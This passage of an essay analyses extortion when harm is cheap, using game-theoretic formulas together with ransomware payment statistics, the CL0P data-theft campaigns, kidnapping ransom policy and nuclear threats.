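If cheap computing lets many people make threats, a large, well-known target might end up in this position. Refusing would then make more sense than it does against a single extortionist. But a large group of extortionists is also more likely to include someone who is vengeful, or who committed to her threat before hearing about Bob's policy.

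### Punishing extortion together

Baumann suggests in *Research priorities for preventing threats* that extortion today may be prevented mainly by being illegal. The punishment has to outweigh what the threatener expects to gain, which is difficult when harm costs little to inflict. If Alice expects to make $4,750 and has a one in five chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be worse for her than losing $23,750. At *k* = 99, the Nash transfer for the same $500 threat is $24,500, so the penalty has to be worse than losing $122,500.

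She may own far less than that, since she needed only $500 to make the threat. In that case fines won't deter her, but prison might. Baumann suggests ensuring that future agents are vulnerable or risk-averse enough for punishment to deter them. He also asks whether it would be possible to check if someone is being extorted before letting them transfer money.

Enforcement costs money, and everyone would prefer that someone else pay for it. Suppose twenty people each expect to lose $1,000 to extortion, and a $10,000 police force would prevent all of it. If they split the bill, each saves $500. But no one would pay $10,000 alone to avoid losing $1,000, and each would be better off if the other nineteen paid. Baumann expects the most vulnerable people to contribute the most, all else being equal. Because extortion destroys value overall, people who don't know whether they will be threateners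 or targets also have a reason to support enforcement, unlike those who are confident they will always be threateners.

Free-riding can also make a group harder to extort. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals that all twenty people care about, each person may refuse to pay in the hope that the others will. Anyone who does pay may find that Alice mistreats the animals anyway because the others didn't pay.

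How many people object to a threat depends partly on what it targets. Almost everyone would hate Alice if she threatened to torture people, but most may not care if she threatens simulated flies. Bob can then count on their help only if they object to extortion itself. Baumann thinks this kind of disapproval may be especially valuable because it protects people with unusual values.

The people who would punish Alice face the same problem she does. After she has done the harm, punishing her costs money and doesn't undo it, so she may doubt that they will follow through. But they also want to deter future extortionists, and Baumann thinks it is psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion.

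## What ransomware, kidnapping and threats between states show

Ransomware gangs are a real example of extortionists who can do harm cheaply. They break into an organisation's computers, encrypt its files so they can't be read without a key, and offer to sell the key. Many gangs now also copy the files and threaten to publish them, and some skip the encryption.

Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells security software, puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million per incident. If an attack cost the gang $50,000 per victim, which is only a guess, *k* would be 34 and the Nash transfer would be $825,000. In practice many victims refuse to pay, although in Nash's model every victim reaches a deal.

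### How many victims pay

The longest series comes from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Its owner, Veeam, sells backup software. According to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, victims paid in an average of 77% of Coveware's cases in 2019 and 24% in 2025. In its edition for the second quarter of 2026, Veeam reports a record low of 19% and warns that these cases aren't a representative sample. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the rate rose slightly in the third quarter, but that nearly 80% of incidents still ended without payment.

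Victims who paid in that quarter paid a median of $400,000 and an average of about $1 million. The quarter before, the median was $150,000 and the average almost $1.9 million, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). A few very large payments can change the average a lot.

Ransomware gangs' total receipts barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, counted about $820 million in 2025 and expects the figure to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. Its total for 2024 is $892 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. A competitor, TRM Labs, puts the 2025 total at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026). Chainalysis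 also found that claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, so gangs made less money per claimed attack.

Estimates of the share of victims who pay vary widely. Proofpoint, another security company, found that 54% pay, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) reports a rate below 10%, from an analysis of victims whose decisions became public. *Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, uses files from the Dutch police and from a company that helps victims recover.

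| Who is counted | Period | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Victims whose decision became public (DCOD) | January to August 2026 | just under 9% |
| Coveware's cases (Veeam) | April to June 2026 | 19% |
| Victims known only from Dutch police files (Meurs and colleagues) | 2019 to 2022 | 21% |
| Chainalysis' estimate (The Record) | 2025 | 28% |
| Survey of victims whose files were encrypted (Sophos) | 2026 survey | 48% |
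| Victims known only from the Dutch recovery company (Meurs and colleagues) | 2020 to 2022 | 52% |
| Proofpoint's survey (SC Media) | published in 2026 | 54% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which victims are counted. Victims have good reasons to keep a payment secret, so the decisions that become public will understate how often victims pay. Victims who hire a recovery company may have worse problems than those who only call the police.

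The sources also show different trends. Chainalysis' rate fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, with most of the drop in the last year, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Sophos' 48% is close to its four-year average. Sophos counts only victims whose files were encrypted, so part of the fall elsewhere may reflect attackers' move towards stealing data, because victims are less willing to pay over stolen data.

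Gangs can stay in business at low payment rates, which fits the earlier result that cheap harm can remain profitable when most targets refuse. If one victim in five pays $400,000, an average attack brings in $80,000, and the gang makes a profit as long as it spends less than that per attack.

### What backups, insurance and bans change

In the Dutch data, 11% of victims who could fully restore their files from backups paid the ransom, compared with 58% of those whose backups had failed. Only 27% of victims with no backups paid, perhaps because companies with valuable files are more likely to keep backups.

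After adjusting for other differences between victims, Meurs and colleagues found that full backups cut the odds of payment by a factor of about 27 compared with having none. The raw percentages imply a factor of only 3, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the adjustments. Veeam attributes two thirds of decisions to pay to backups being unavailable when needed. Veeam sells backup software and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the Dutch data from Meurs and colleagues also link backups to fewer payments.

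*Ransomware Economics* separates the decision to pay a ransom from the decision about how much to pay, and finds that different factors matter for each. Insured victims paid more often than uninsured ones (44% against 24%), but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. Among victims who paid, those with insurance paid 2.7 times as much. Victims whose data had been stolen were also no more likely to pay after adjustment, but their payments were 4.4 times as large.

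Other research on insurance is broadly consistent with this. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examined 481 attacks and again found no evidence that insurance makes payment more likely, though insured victims got smaller discounts. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and MacColl, 2023) reports interviews with 65 professionals, who disagreed about whether insured victims pay more often.

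If a gang asks for less, its victims may also spend less on backups. In the model in *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017), a victim pays if the demand is no higher than the data loss it expects, and decides beforehand how much to spend on backups. It takes the risk of an attack into account if it expects a high ransom, but otherwise prepares only for ordinary accidents. Alice has a similar reason to keep her demands modest, because a large demand might persuade Bob to buy a lock.

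There is much less evidence about banning payments. DCOD credits bans on payments by public bodies in North Carolina and the United Kingdom with encouraging more victims to refuse publicly, although in August 2025 Meurs and colleagues still described a British ban as a proposal. The share of publicly known decisions that ended in payment had already fallen from over 29% to just under 8% by 2025, and a ban gives victims another reason to hide a payment. Public bodies seem to need some help refusing, since 72% of local and state governments in Sophos' survey paid, more than in any other sector.

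### The same attack with fewer and fewer payments

A gang called CL0P has run nearly the same operation five times. It buys a zero-day in software that many organisations use to store or transfer files, steals as much data as it can and demands money from each victim. It doesn't encrypt anything. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid, based on the cases Coveware handled.

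| Software attacked | Year | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | over 100 | close to 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100 to 150 | close to 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | several hundred | none that Coveware recorded |

The zero-day for the first attack reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, and Coveware thinks the gang earned tens of millions from it. If the zero-day cost $300,000 and there were 100 victims, it cost $3,000 per victim. For a while, cheap attacks let the gang make up for refusals by attacking more victims, though this works only if some of them pay. If 2.5% of victims had paid, MOVEit would have produced 50 to 75 payments, compared with about 25 for Accellion.

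The drop might have happened because the stolen data mattered less. Coveware says that many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what the gang had taken, and that the Cleo data wasn't very sensitive. The fifth attack, on Oracle's business software in 2025, is a useful test of this explanation because the data was often sensitive and most victims couldn't tell what was missing. It still produced one of the lowest levels of payment of any CL0P campaign.

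Coveware's explanation is that victims have learned how little they get by paying. Victims who pay usually still have to notify regulators, may still be sued, and can't check whether the gang has deleted its copy of their data. When police raided the LockBit gang in 2024, they found data that victims had paid to have deleted. In 2026, leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group included the names of several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

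The earlier formula for partial assurance shows how much this can matter. Suppose a leak would cost a company $2 million, and the company thinks the chance of a leak is 90% if it refuses to pay and 10% if it pays. It should pay up to $1.6 million. If it comes to believe that the chance is 70% even after payment, the most it should pay falls to $400,000, even though the gang's costs and the harm from a leak are the same.

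A key for encrypted files is easier to check, and gangs usually deliver one. Of the 119 victims who paid in the larger Dutch study, three got no key and eight got one that came late, was partial or didn't work at first. Nine faced another demand after paying. In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of Coveware's clients paid when the gang had stolen data without encrypting anything, compared with 19% overall.

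Some victims still pay large sums for a promise they can't check. The Silent Ransom Group targets law firms, whose files can ruin their clients, and the large payments it received were a main reason that the average ransom payment reported by Coveware almost tripled in that quarter.

### A real demand in the formulas

Meurs and colleagues describe a company that paid a gang €10,000 in 2021. The gang then claimed that this was the price for a single server and asked for about €1.3 million more. The company had no backups. It refused, and spent €2.5 to €3.5 million on recovery. (The study alters its figures slightly to keep victims anonymous.)

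If the loss was €3 million and the attack cost the gang €10,000, which is a guess, the threat ratio is 300 and the Nash transfer is about €1.5 million, slightly more than the gang demanded. Baumann's *r*₁ is 130 and his *r*₂ is 0.76, so the demand satisfies all three of his conditions. Demands this large would be profitable until about 99% of victims refused. According to every formula based only on costs and losses, the company should have paid.

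But the company had just paid this gang and not got what it expected. A second payment might also have achieved nothing, so it was worth making only if the chance of success was above 1.3/3, or 43%. Even with a working key, some costs remain, since Coveware's clients take eight days on average to recover. If €1 million of the bill would have remained even with a working key, the chance had to be above 65%. The company may also have expected recovery to cost less than it did.

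Comparing the losses of victims who paid a ransom with those of victims who refused is a poor way to judge whether to pay. In 2023 one American casino company reportedly paid a $15 million ransom. Another, MGM, refused and estimated its damage at over $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. Coveware's Ray Umerley calls the two cases "apples to avocados". The attackers had stolen different data and encrypted different systems, so the difference in losses doesn't show that paying saved money.

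Real negotiations fall between a take-it-or-leave-it demand and Nash's equal split. Meurs and colleagues also examined 237 negotiation transcripts. Nobody paid in conversations of ten messages or fewer. In those with over a hundred messages, the average discount was 65% and about 45% of victims paid. Longer conversations may not have caused these differences, since victims who never intended to pay had little reason to keep writing. LockBit 3.0 cut its price by only 8% on average and was paid by 7% of its targets, while Akira, another gang, gave an average discount of 22% and was paid by 33%.

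### What kidnapping adds

A hostage is in some ways like an encryption key. The family can check that the kidnapper has handed over the right person, and the kidnapper loses his leverage over them if he kills the hostage. But the best protection for ransomware victims is a backup, and a hostage's family has no equivalent.

Governments that refuse to pay ransoms argue that paying encourages more abductions. Ransomware offers only weak evidence on this. Proofpoint found that 22% of British victims who paid faced further extortion, and Veeam cites a figure that 69% of payers reported more than one attack. Neither figure is compared with the rate among similar victims who refused to pay, so neither shows that paying caused the later attacks. Most of the people a ransom might harm are strangers to the person who pays it.

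Refusing to pay ransoms can be worse than paying, even if paying causes more abductions. Suppose families value a hostage's life at $5 million and the usual ransom is $1 million. If everyone pays and there are ten abductions, the total loss is $10 million. If a ban halves the number of abductions but the other five hostages die, the loss is $25 million. By the earlier formula for refusal, the ban has to prevent more than 80% of abductions to be worthwhile. A smaller reduction could be enough if kidnappers spend ransoms on weapons, or if many of them release hostages without payment.

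The effect of refusing to pay ransoms is hard to measure because governments sometimes pay in secret, and because countries that pay may differ from those that don't in other ways, such as where their citizens travel. A kidnapper may also not learn a hostage's nationality until after the abduction, in which case even a well-known policy of refusal can't protect that hostage from being taken.

### Why nuclear threats are a different case

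Nuclear states cannot extract whatever they want from states without nuclear weapons, even though the weapons do far more damage than they cost. A theory based on cheap harm alone would get this wrong because it leaves out what happens to the threatener afterwards, as in Baumann's Cold War example.

Suppose a state demands a province worth $10 billion and threatens $1 trillion of damage. If it counts only the $100 million cost of the weapon, it stands to gain 100 times what it risks, and the threat is worth making unless the chance of refusal is at least 99%. But if carrying out the threat would cost it $2 trillion in retaliation and lost trade, it stands to gain only 0.5% of what it risks. Even a 1% chance of refusal would then make the threat lose money on average. The target can do the same arithmetic, so it has good reason to think the threat is a bluff.

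This prediction rests on invented numbers. The political scientist Todd Sechser has collected data on demands backed by military threats, and he and Matthew Fuhrmann have studied whether nuclear arms help states win concessions. Such work addresses the question more directly than the arithmetic does, but success rates are hard to interpret. States choose which threats to make, and may keep quiet when they expect a refusal. Some targets give in before anyone threatens them openly. A state may also surrender a province because the other side's army could simply seize it. As Schelling's distinction between taking and hurting suggests, such a concession is weak evidence about the power to hurt.

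### What best explains who pays

The best predictor of whether a ransomware victim pays is whether it has an alternative. In the Dutch data, having working backups matters more than almost any other factor. The cost of an attack to the gang explains much less, since the share of CL0P's victims who paid fell from about 25% to none while its method stayed almost the same. Low costs mostly explain why gangs keep attacking when so many victims refuse to pay.

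The size of the loss seems to affect how much victims pay more than whether they pay. Victims with stolen data or higher revenue pay larger ransoms, but are no more likely to pay after adjustment for other factors.

An extortionist needs the victim to believe both the threat and the promise to relent if the victim complies. Ransomware victims rarely have reason to doubt the threat, because the gang has already locked their files and can publish stolen data with almost no effort. They have much more reason to doubt the promise. The target of a nuclear threat probably has more reason to doubt the threat than the promise, and that doubt may matter more than anything else.

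The target's alternatives partly determine *k*. Good backups lower it, just as a cheaper charity did for Bob. The evidence therefore counts against predicting leverage from the attacker's costs alone, but it doesn't show that a correctly measured *k* is irrelevant.

Alice's threats to create suffering resemble ransomware in that the harm takes few resources to cause. But ransomware victims have police, regulators and insurers, and gangs that want future victims to pay have a reason to deliver working decryption keys. If one civilisation made a single enormous threat against another, there might be no such institutions, and the threatener might have no such reason to keep its word.

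The largest difference is that files can be restored from a backup, while a backup of a mind doesn't undo pain it has already felt. Bob can still spend his money preventing other suffering, as in the charity example, but that helps different victims.

Alice could keep a copy of her program, so her promise to stop is also more like a promise to delete stolen data than like an encryption key. Most victims of pure data theft refuse to pay. Some of the largest payments came from law firms that had unusually damaging secrets and no way to get them back. Bob would be in much the same position if he cared intensely about suffering.
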